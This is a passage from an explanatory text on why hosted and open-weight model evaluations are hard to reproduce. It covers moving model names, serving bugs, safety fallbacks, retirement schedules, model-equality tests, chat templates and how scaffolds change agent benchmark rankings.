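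When a task needs live websites or services, the evaluator can run all the models on it within the same few hours, in random order, and repeat this on several days. A redesigned page or a slow server then affects every model about equally. The scores will still change from month to month, but the differences between models should be steadier.

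## What can change behind a hosted model's name

Running all the models within a few hours also guards against changes in the models themselves. An evaluator who uses a hosted model sends requests to a name, such as `gpt-6-astra`, and the company that runs the service decides what answers them. At least five things can change while the evaluator's code stays the same. A snapshot, which is a fixed version of a hosted model, prevents only the first:

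| Change | Example | Does a snapshot prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| The name moves to new weights (model parameters) | OpenAI's `chat-latest` moved four times between May and October 2026 | Yes |
| The company changes its serving software, hardware or numerical precision | Three bugs degraded Claude models in August and September 2025 | No |
| The company adds instructions or safeguards | Claude Fable 5 returned with a stricter safety filter in July 2026 | No |
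| A different model answers some requests | Claude Opus 4.8 stands in for Fable 5 on some topics | No |
| The company retires the model | Claude Sonnet 4.5 became unavailable on 30 November 2026 | No |

### Names that move to new weights

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) drew wide attention to the problem by comparing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. In the study's first version, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less capable.

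Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). The test used only prime numbers, and when they tried composite numbers, the March version usually called those prime too. They concluded that GPT-4's default answer had changed, not its ability. The June version had also started to put formatting marks around its code, which the test did not remove before running it. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found that accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, so the objection is stronger for the code than for the primes.

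Even a harmless change in a model's behaviour can ruin a replication. If the model starts putting formatting marks around its code, a scaffold that runs the reply as a command would fail, and the agent's score would collapse even if the code was as good as before.

Some model names are intended to point to different models over time. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that `chat-latest`, which gives developers the model currently used in ChatGPT, switched to a different model on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Names that include a version number can change in the same way. OpenAI released `gpt-5.3-chat-latest` on 3 March 2026 and pointed it at a newer model 13 days later.

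Many current models have no dated name, so evaluators can't follow the usual advice to choose one. GPT-5.5 has the snapshot `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`, but OpenAI lists its GPT-6.1, GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 models only under undated names. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has only one entry, `gpt-6-astra`, in its list of "snapshots and aliases" for that model. The name alone doesn't show whether an evaluator is using a snapshot, which stays fixed, or an alias, which can later point to a different version.

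Anthropic has also dropped dates from its model names, but it promises that each new name refers to one fixed snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, this applies to every model since the Claude 4.6 generation, and the company never updates a snapshot's weights or configuration. Older models have both a fixed name and one that can change what it refers to. For example, `claude-haiku-4-5-20251001` is fixed, while `claude-haiku-4-5` points to the most recent snapshot of that version. Outsiders can't check these claims because they can't inspect the weights.

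### Changes to the serving software

Anthropic's promise doesn't cover the software around the model, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens. The company says updates to this software occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, but faults in the same kind of software have caused larger differences.

In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), an incident report, links to a postmortem that traces the complaints to three bugs:

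- From 5 August, the service sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could read much longer prompts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. After a routine change to load balancing on 29 August, it affected 16% in the worst hour.
- From 25 August, a configuration error on some servers made the model occasionally produce tokens that did not belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer or mistakes in the syntax of code.
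- Another update exposed a compiler bug that could make the software overlook the most likely token when it picked the next one.

None of the bugs came from heavy demand (InfoQ, 2025), so they are separate from the rounding differences that batching causes on a busy server. The weights had not changed either, so specifying `claude-sonnet-4-20250514` would not have prevented the faulty answers.

The routing bug was a particular problem for agents. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected was much smaller, since each person sends many requests. Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there. In an evaluation, the bug would have badly damaged a few trials and left most others untouched, which would have looked much like ordinary variation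 between trials.

Anthropic did not catch the problem in its own evaluations, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Since the fault barely changed the company's scores, it may not have changed other people's benchmark scores from those weeks much either. But nobody can now check a particular trial unless the evaluator kept its trajectory and recorded when it ran.

OpenAI has had similar faults more recently. It released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026, and three days later fixed a bug that had impaired their understanding of images, without changing the models' names. OpenAI recommended that developers working with images rerun their evaluations. An agent that operates a computer by looking at screenshots could therefore have scored lower on 23 September than on 26 September with identical settings.

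Improvements to a hosted service can change evaluation results just as faults can. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* announced that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex were running about 40% faster with unchanged weights. A speed-up of that size would cut an 18-second reply to about 13 seconds, so the 90-step agent described earlier would finish in 27 minutes instead of missing its 30-minute limit. Faster software may also use different kernels and therefore round differently.

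A model can also run on several kinds of hardware under one name. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, a request on Amazon's Bedrock service to the model name with the prefix `jp.` may go to a data centre in Tokyo or Osaka, while the prefix `global.` allows about 30 regions. Some regions also have an endpoint that keeps every request within that region, which narrows the range of machines that may handle it but doesn't guarantee that they are all alike.

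### Safeguards and substitute models

Hidden instructions are harder to document than bugs because a service can add them to the prompt without showing the user. Even a tiny addition can matter, as the date in Llama 3.2's prompt template did. Anthropic's promise covers a model's "configuration", but the company does not specify whether that includes text the service adds.

Safeguards are better documented. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that look for possible misuse. If they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older, weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions and that it told users each time.

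That figure is an average over all customers. A benchmark with many security or biology tasks would trigger the classifiers much more often, so its score would partly reflect Opus 4.8's performance.

What happens to a flagged request also depends on how the evaluator reaches the model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a refusal by default and passes the request to another model only if the developer has requested this with the `fallbacks` setting. The refusal counts as a normal response, not an error, and can have no content. A scaffold that doesn't check for refusals may therefore treat it as an empty answer and record a failure.

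With `fallbacks` on, one flagged step can change which model answers the rest of a trial. Suppose an agent based on Fable 5 has to repair a security flaw in 40 steps, and the classifier flags step 12. Opus 4.8 answers that step. For about the next hour, the API usually sends requests in the same conversation straight to Opus 4.8, to avoid the cost of attempts that Fable 5 would probably decline again. The leaderboard would list the repair under Fable 5, even though Opus 4.8 did most of the work.

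The evaluator can detect this substitution because each response includes the name of the model that produced it. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, records that name for every response when it uses Anthropic's fallbacks, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*. An intermediary may also substitute a model for reasons unrelated to safety. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* describes a feature that tries the next model on the developer's list after a rate limit, an outage or a refusal. An evaluator should leave this feature off, because otherwise which model gets scored may depend on how busy the services were.

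Ordinary prompts can trigger refusals. One of Anthropic's classifiers blocks requests for the model's private reasoning, and the company lists a "reasoning" field in a tool's input as a common trigger. Many scaffolds ask the model to fill in such a field before each action. Anthropic doesn't suggest another model to use after these refusals, so the evaluator has to change the prompt. Another classifier, meant to stop people from developing competing AI models, sometimes flags harmless machine-learning work.

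Safeguards can also change after a model's release. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. Anthropic restored it on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. If an evaluator ran a coding benchmark on 10 June and again on 2 July, the second run probably had more refusals or substitutions, even though the model's name and weights were the same.

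As a further safeguard, OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra while it works as an agent, and this monitoring can stop a conversation for review. Evaluators need to record these stops separately from failures, because they are weak evidence of whether the model could have finished the task.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the safeguards in the score, since customers can't turn them off and an agent that gets refusals on security tasks is less useful for security work. But someone who wants to know what the model is capable of needs the affected trials separated out. Reporting the number of refusals and substitutions next to the score serves both kinds of reader.

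### Open-weight models on other companies' servers

An evaluator who rents an open-weight model from a hosting company still relies on someone else's software. The company may use its own version of an inference engine or an outdated prompt template. It may also quantise the model, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory and money.

Epoch AI tested how much the choice of host matters by running several open-weight models from 2025 on GPQA-Diamond, changing only the provider. GPQA-Diamond is a set of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. The models were gpt-oss 120B at three levels of reasoning effort, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch AI averaged four runs for each combination, instead of the usual 8 to 32, to save money.

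Scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts. Epoch AI found several causes:

- **Rate limits.** Some providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, especially for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter.
- **Cut-off answers.** Some returned empty or incomplete answers although the model had not reached its token limit.
- **Undisclosed limits.** SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras allowed fewer output tokens than they advertised, even when the request asked for more.
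- **A lost setting.** Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning effort for gpt-oss from OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

Epoch AI excluded providers whose token limits were clearly too low for a model. For example, gpt-oss 120B needs more than 32,000 tokens for this benchmark, and several providers did not allow that many.

The scores depend heavily on how Epoch AI counted errors. It retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong. If a model answers 80% of its completed requests correctly, but 5% of all requests still fail after the retries, it scores 76%. For its public benchmark results, Epoch AI normally repeats failed requests until no errors remain, which would give the same provider 80%. The first score suits a customer choosing a host, and the second suits a researcher comparing models.

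Some of the smaller differences may also be noise. In another test on the same benchmark, Epoch AI found that average scores between 74% and 80% were not significantly different, because the benchmark has so few questions. The cut-off answers and the lost setting are better evidence that providers differ than a gap of two or three points.

Providers served the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3, and Epoch AI says other new releases have also had early bugs that providers fixed over time. Evaluators want to publish results soon after a release, so they tend to test open-weight models when hosting is least reliable. If they test a closed model through its developer's own API in the same week, part of any lead it has may come from better hosting.

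A developer's own API is also a natural reference for its open-weight model. But Epoch AI points out that these APIs often have weaker data security than third-party hosts, which is a reason not to send them private benchmark questions.

The GPQA-Diamond results don't show how much providers affect agents. An agent sends many requests per task, so an error is more likely. If 0.5% of requests fail and a trial needs 60, about a quarter of trials contain at least one failure. However, a scaffold that retries may recover from nearly all of these failures. An agent can also sometimes continue after a cut-off answer, while a model with only one chance to answer a question cannot.

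Epoch AI also included an agent benchmark, the retail part of τ-bench. GLM-4.6 played both the agent and the simulated customer, through the same provider. Some people run the benchmark this way, but a faulty provider would affect the customer as well as the agent. To measure the effect on the agent alone, an evaluator would have to keep the customer on one server and change only the agent's provider.

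### How outsiders can detect a change

The simplest check is to save any identifying information that comes with each response. Besides the model's name, this may include a fingerprint of the server's configuration, like the one OpenAI introduced with its seed parameter. A new fingerprint is good evidence of a change, but an unchanged one is weaker evidence of stability because the company decides what the fingerprint covers.

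Evaluators can also send the same set of short prompts before, during and after an evaluation and test whether the replies come from the same distribution, meaning that each possible reply is as likely as it was before. Checking for identical text doesn't work, because hosted models rarely return exactly the same reply twice.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this into a formal test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). The user collects replies from the hosted model and from a trusted copy, such as the original weights on a local server, and then measures how similar the replies are. Their preferred measure of similarity, k, counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. The test statistic is the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

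MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)],

where x and x′ are two replies from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two replies from the hosted model, and E stands for the average over many such pairs. If the two models are the same, replies from different models match as often as replies from one model, and the result is zero.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible replies, A and B. The trusted copy returns A 60% of the time and the hosted model returns it 90% of the time. Two replies from the trusted copy match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and two from the hosted model match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A reply from the trusted copy matches one from the hosted model with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. The statistic is therefore 0.52 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

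With a limited number of replies, the result is rarely exactly zero, even for identical models. One way to judge it is to pool all the replies and repeatedly split them at random into two groups, recalculating the statistic each time. If only 1% of these random splits give a value as large as the original, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gao and colleagues tried their test on models they had deliberately altered, for instance by quantising or fine-tuning them. With an average of only 10 replies per prompt, the test typically detected an alteration about three times out of four (median power 77.4%). They then tested commercial services that offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024. For 11 of the 31 combinations of model and provider, the replies followed a different distribution from those generated with Meta's published weights.

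A significant test result means that two sets of evaluation results may come from different systems and that the comparison needs a closer look. It does not identify the cause or show that one system is worse. For example, a provider that ignores the temperature setting would fail the test even if nothing were wrong with the model's weights. The test result also doesn't predict how far an agent's score will move.

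The evaluator has no trusted copy of a closed model, so they can only compare today's replies with older ones from the same service. This test can show that something has changed since then, but not that the service was working properly at the start.

Rare faults are also easy to miss. When Anthropic's routing bug sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, a batch of 100 test prompts would have had a 45% chance of containing no misrouted requests, and one odd reply among 100 would not have stood out. In the worst hour, about 16 of the 100 would have been misrouted. Test prompts spread over the whole evaluation are more likely to catch such an episode than a single batch at the start.

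Researchers have since looked for more sensitive tests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin et al., 2025) uses the probabilities that some services report for each token. One output token per request was enough to detect a single step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The method works only if the service reports these probabilities, and GPT-6 Astra's does not.

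A dishonest provider is harder to catch than a careless one because it could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the full model. Cai, Shi and colleagues examined such strategies in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) and found that quantised models, and providers that substitute another model only some of the time, are hard to detect from text alone. According to Epoch AI, detecting quantisation from outside also requires a correctly configured local copy of the model, knowledge of the provider's inference engine, and access to settings such as the seed.

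### When a model is retired

Retirement is the easiest change to notice, because requests simply fail. Companies publish the dates in advance. At the start of December 2026, the schedules in Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and on the corresponding page from OpenAI included these:

| Model | Notice given | Last day or earliest retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 April 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
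| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | none yet | not before 9 November 2027 |

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. OpenAI's stated minimum is six months for generally available models and three months for specialised versions, unless safety or legal reasons require a faster schedule. However, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting only three months. Preview models may disappear after about two weeks, so they are a poor choice for any published comparison.

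These periods are short compared with the life of a research paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available on Anthropic's API for 14 months. If a team had tested it in its first week, spent six months on the study and waited another six for reviews, others would have had about two months to check the published result. Yagubyan's 2026 study of agent consistency included Claude Sonnet 4, which is no longer on Anthropic's API, and GPT-4.1, which has weeks left. OpenAI's announced shutdown dates for the two versions of GPT-4 that Chen and colleagues compared were 26 March and 23 October 2026, so their comparison can no longer be repeated on OpenAI's API.

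Once a company retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can exactly repeat an experiment that used it. The successor has different weights, so a different result could mean that the original finding was wrong or that it doesn't apply to the new model. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make old models available again, but until then outside evaluators can't use the preserved weights.

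Researchers can sometimes keep using a model after its developer retires it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for Claude models, so a model may remain available there for longer. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. Neither option provides permanent access, and a new host may use different serving software.

Model retirement also affects benchmarks that use a hosted model as a judge or simulated customer. Those that use GPT-4o in either role will need to replace it by 14 January 2027. Evaluators can regrade saved work with a new judge, but they have to rerun every agent with a new simulated customer, because the old customer's replies shaped what the agents did.

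### Weights pinned by digest

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. The evaluator publishes a digest of each file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. Anyone who repeats the study can compute the digests of their own copy and compare them to confirm that they have the same files. With SHA-256, a common method, a digest has 64 characters, and changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different digest.

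A model's name on a download site doesn't identify a fixed set of files, because developers sometimes correct a prompt template or configuration file after release and keep the same name. The template, the configuration and the tokenizer (which divides text into tokens) need digests, just as the weights do, because each of them can change what the model receives or how the engine runs it.

Matching digests show that two people have the same files, but the generated text also depends on the inference engine, its settings and the hardware. An evaluator can pin the engine by storing it in a container image and publishing the image's digest. The same prompts should then give the same tokens, provided the deterministic mode works and the chip is of the same type. Unlike the software, the chip can't be archived as a file, so a laboratory that repeats the study in ten years may struggle to find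 an H100.

Digests also can't verify which model is running on someone else's server. A hosting company can publish the correct digest and still run a quantised copy, and its customers would need statistical tests to detect this.

If a table compares open-weight and closed models, other researchers can rerun the open-weight evaluations years later and look for mistakes, provided the evaluators ran those models themselves and published the digests. They can rerun the closed-model evaluations only until the models' retirement dates, and even before then they can't be sure that the same system is answering.

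## Whether identical prompts treat models equally

When an evaluator sends the same prompt to ten models, the models receive different inputs, even if every hosted service stays the same throughout the evaluation. Software between the evaluator and each model adds text to the prompt, reformats it and sometimes deletes part of it, in ways that differ from model to model.

### From one message to two inputs

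Suppose a scaffold sends the message "Find out why the login test fails" to two models, along with the description of a tool that runs shell commands. A model reads a single sequence of tokens, so the messages and the tool description first have to become one text. The chat template, a short program that developers supply with each model, does this conversion. It adds markers that show who wrote each message: the system, the user, the model or a tool. For two invented models, the results could differ as follows:

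| Part of the input | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | A special token before and after each message | A different token, followed by the writer's role |
| System text | "You are a helpful assistant" | None |
| Tool description | JSON, a structured data format, inside the system text | Function definitions in a separate message |
| Required form of a tool call | A JSON object | The command between two tags |
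| Reasoning from earlier steps | Deleted | Kept |

An evaluator can't remove these differences by forcing one template on both models. Developers train each model on its own markers, and a model given another model's markers may not detect where the user's message ends. "The same prompt" therefore means the same text before each model's template adds its markers. On a closed API, the evaluator usually can't see the resulting text.

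Evaluation software can also send different system messages to different models. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's simple-evals library sends a one-sentence system message to OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, a long one to Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none to reasoning models.

The same model can respond differently to the same prompt through two interfaces. In a discussion of *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior*, a user reports that GPT-4o mini always answered one prompt with only a verdict through Responses, but added detailed reasoning through Chat Completions. Hidden text or a different template could explain this, but users can't inspect either.

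The format of tool calls matters because a scaffold may reject a sensible action that has the wrong syntax. Some models learn to edit files by writing a patch, and others by giving the old text and its replacement. Design Arena's *Agentic Harness* ("harness" is another word for scaffold) describes a compromise in which most models get the same tools, but a few model families get their developers' own file-editing tools. Scaffolds can also accept more than one format. For example, the one in ARC Prize's *Benchmarking agent* takes an action either as JSON or as ordinary text that names it.

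### Whether a model can reread its reasoning

Reasoning models usually generate reasoning before each tool call. When the scaffold sends the conversation back for the next step, it may include that reasoning or leave it out. Without the reasoning, the conversation shows that the model searched a certain file, but not which hypotheses it was considering or had already ruled out.

MiniMax (2025), the developer of the open-weight model M2, found that keeping the reasoning raised M2's score from 64 to 87 on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, but only from 67.2 to 69.4 on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI attributes the 23-point difference to using MiniMax's own API instead of the standard Chat Completions format, which has no way to send the reasoning back. But MiniMax also found scaffolds that dropped the reasoning when using a format that supports it.

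In *Migrate to the Responses API*, OpenAI reports a smaller gain for its own models, a 3% improvement on SWE-bench from using Responses with the same prompt and setup. OpenAI does not specify whether this means percent or percentage points. Both companies measured their own models and had a reason to promote their own interfaces.

Independent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games that an agent has to work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the non-profit behind the benchmark, used a deliberately plain scaffold that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The scaffold also discarded the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

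OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test that kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion of old messages with compaction, which summarises them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways itself. Its standard scaffold let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write, while a "provider adapter" used OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores on games that are not public:

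| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the reasoning effort changed the score by up to 45 points with the standard scaffold but by only about 3 with the adapter. An evaluator who used only the standard scaffold would have greatly overestimated how much reasoning effort matters for these games in general.

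### Three meanings of a fair comparison

Whether ARC Prize's standard scaffold was unfair to OpenAI depends on what "fair" means. Evaluators use the word in at least three ways:

| Meaning | What the evaluator makes equal | Question it answers | Who needs the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same inputs | Prompts, tools and scaffold | Which model works best in this scaffold? | A company replacing the model in its own agent |
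| Best supported setup | The effort spent on finding a good setup for each model | Which combination of model and scaffold can do the most? | A buyer of finished products, or a safety evaluator looking for dangerous abilities |
| Same budget | Tokens, time or money | Which agent achieves most with these resources? | A customer with a fixed budget |

Evaluators can limit tokens, time or money whether the scaffold is shared or tuned, so they have to specify both the scaffold and the budget.

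OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes a similar distinction. To measure what a model can do, it recommends the strongest setup a capable user would reasonably choose. To compare models, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using either one shared scaffold or a set of standard scaffolds chosen in advance. For coding, it suggests OpenAI's Codex CLI as a shared scaffold. Codex is open source, but OpenAI optimised it for its own models, so a rival could reasonably object to its use.

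### Arguments for shared and tuned scaffolds

Using the same scaffold for every model, like using the same temperature, gives an evaluator fewer chances to favour one of them. Epoch AI warns against customising the scaffold for each model for this reason, and considers a standard scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent usually sufficient for comparing models.

An evaluation that uses a simple, open-source scaffold is also easier to repeat. Commercial scaffolds change often, and some adjust the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator can't see or control, as Epoch AI notes about agents on Terminal-Bench. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), an analysis of the public SWE-bench leaderboard, reports that three submissions pairing one such scaffold, epam-ai-run, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks on different dates. A report that named only the scaffold and the model would not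 distinguish these results, which differ by as many as 116 tasks.

The argument for tuning the scaffold to each model is that a shared scaffold favors some models over others. Its author may have developed it with one model, or it may lack a feature that another model learned to rely on. Few customers would delete GPT-6 Astra's reasoning after every action, so the model's score with its reasoning deleted doesn't predict how well it will work for them.

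However, a developer's own scaffold is not always the best for its models. METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete, compared Claude Code and Codex with its own general-purpose scaffolds in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) and found no significant advantage for either product. When METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, Claude Code beat a simple loop of actions and observations in 50.7% of the samples for Claude Opus 4.5. Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5% of the samples for GPT-5.

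METR suggests that products like Codex and Claude Code are mostly built for people who check in on the work, whereas the agents METR tests work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help, though there was no user. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% in Anthropic's Claude Code but 68.3% in Mini-SWE-Agent.

One company's scaffold can also suit another company's models. *DAR* (2026), which tests reasoning about rules, found that three of four open-weight Qwen models got their best scores on one set of numerical questions with Claude Code. The open-weight Kimi-K2 did best with Terminus-KIRA, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did much better with Terminus-KIRA than with OpenAI's own Codex. An evaluator therefore can't tell which scaffold is best for a model from who made the model.

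### When the scaffold changes the order of models

On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking. These effects change a ranking only if they differ between models. On 50 SWE-bench tasks in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a collection of standardised agent evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both lost 34 points when moved from the SWE-Agent scaffold to a more general one. Claude fell from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, so Claude's lead stayed at 22 points.

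Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, cite those results and then report an experiment in which the order does change. They ran closed GPT-5.4 and the open-weight models Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold had no retries or checks of the model's work. The improved one added retries and a more selective choice of earlier text to send to the model, and the full one also checked each step and could return to an earlier state. The average scores over two runs were:

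| Scaffold | GPT-5.4 (closed) | Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | GLM-5.1 (open-weight) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.5% | GPT-5.4 |
| Improved | 58.5% | 59.0% | 56.5% | Kimi K2.6 |
| Full | 63.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | GLM-5.1 |

A paper that used only the minimal scaffold could report that the closed model was ahead, and one that used only the full scaffold could report the opposite, even though both gave every model the same prompts and tools. Standardising the scaffold would make either result easier to repeat but would not show which applies more widely. All three models did best with the full scaffold, so comparing each model on its best scaffold would put GLM-5.1 first.

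The reversal may be due to chance. If scores vary between runs about as much as in Bjarnason and colleagues' coding experiments, a difference between two models here has a standard deviation of about 3 points. The largest gap between models in any row is 5 points, less than two standard deviations. The 13-point gain GLM-5.1 got from the scaffold is much harder to attribute to chance.

The same caution applies to *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, in which GPT-4o's rank relative to two Claude models depended on the scaffold. The experiment had only 15 tasks, and one combination's score rose by two tasks when it was rerun unchanged.

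Zhang and colleagues conclude that when models have comparable abilities, the scaffold often has more influence than the model. In their experiment, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, found almost the reverse: the range of the models' effects on scores was 5.2 times that of the scaffolds' effects. They ran each of eight closed models on 54 benchmarks, both in a shared scaffold and in its developer's own.

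The two results are compatible because the studies used very different sets of models. Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar leaderboard scores and varied the scaffold from minimal to elaborate. Shi and colleagues used models ranging from the small GPT-5 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. A ratio of this kind depends on which models and scaffolds are in the study, so it can't show whether models or scaffolds matter more in general.

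Model rankings may hold across scaffolds when the models differ widely in performance. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found that rankings on eight benchmarks stayed roughly the same when new scaffolds appeared, and argues that a scaffold can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one. However, published comparisons often involve models that perform similarly.

### Why more tasks don't solve the problem

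Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated how far agent rankings depend on the scaffold. Their main data came from nine benchmarks on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and included almost 30,000 trials. They used a reliability measure that runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the measured differences between models would persist under other, similar conditions. With an unlimited number of tasks on one benchmark, the reliability of a model ranking is

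R = V / (V + W/s),

where V is the variance in the models' average ability across scaffolds, W is the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds, and s is the number of scaffolds. If V and W are equal, one scaffold gives a reliability of 0.5, two give 0.67 and four give 0.8. The number of tasks doesn't appear in the formula, because more tasks only measure the same combinations more precisely. An effect that raises every model equally doesn't appear either, because it leaves the order unchanged.

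Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking complete agents, each a fixed pair of model and scaffold, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding more similar tasks, no matter how many, would have raised the reliability of the model ranking by at most about 0.1. A leaderboard can therefore be trustworthy for choosing a complete agent but misleading for choosing a model to put into a different scaffold.

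Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly the same models rank under two different scaffolds. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of web tasks, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from almost 0 to 0.58.

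In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) found that more capable models do not necessarily depend less on their scaffold. Starace ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions, and had predicted that the most capable models would be the least sensitive to the scaffold. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 points across the scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's varied by 6.

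The 28-point difference excludes attempts affected by a software fault. Counting those attempts as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain part of the effect. The exact size is therefore uncertain, but Opus was more sensitive than GPT-5.5 by either count.

### How much the wording matters

The best-known study of prompt sensitivity, by Sclar and colleagues in 2024, tested models that are now out of date. Modern reasoning models seem less sensitive on simple questions. When Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, the scores varied no more than in repeated runs with the same prompt. The benchmark is small, though, so an effect of a few points could still go unnoticed.

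Prompts can matter more for agents because they also affect which tools an agent uses, how it checks its work and when it stops. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* reports that GPT-5 got a short prompt that emphasised checking solutions thoroughly, and that the same prompt did not help o3. OpenAI doesn't say how much the prompt affected GPT-5's score. If it raised the score, giving both models the same prompt would have widened the gap between them.

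### Reporting both, with equal effort

Evaluators can report one score for each model in a shared scaffold and another in its best supported setup. ARC Prize now does this for ARC-AGI-3 and labels the scaffold used for each result. The labels matter because comparing scores from different scaffolds can mislead readers. Early news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with the provider adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with the standard scaffold, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW acknowledges in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch article made the same comparison.

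A comparison is also misleading if only one model gets a better setup. In July 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI obtained Sol's score on the public games with its own scaffold, while ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists Opus 5's as an official score. Opus 5 might have gained just as much from a richer setup. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a nearly perfect score for Opus 5 in the company's own scaffold.

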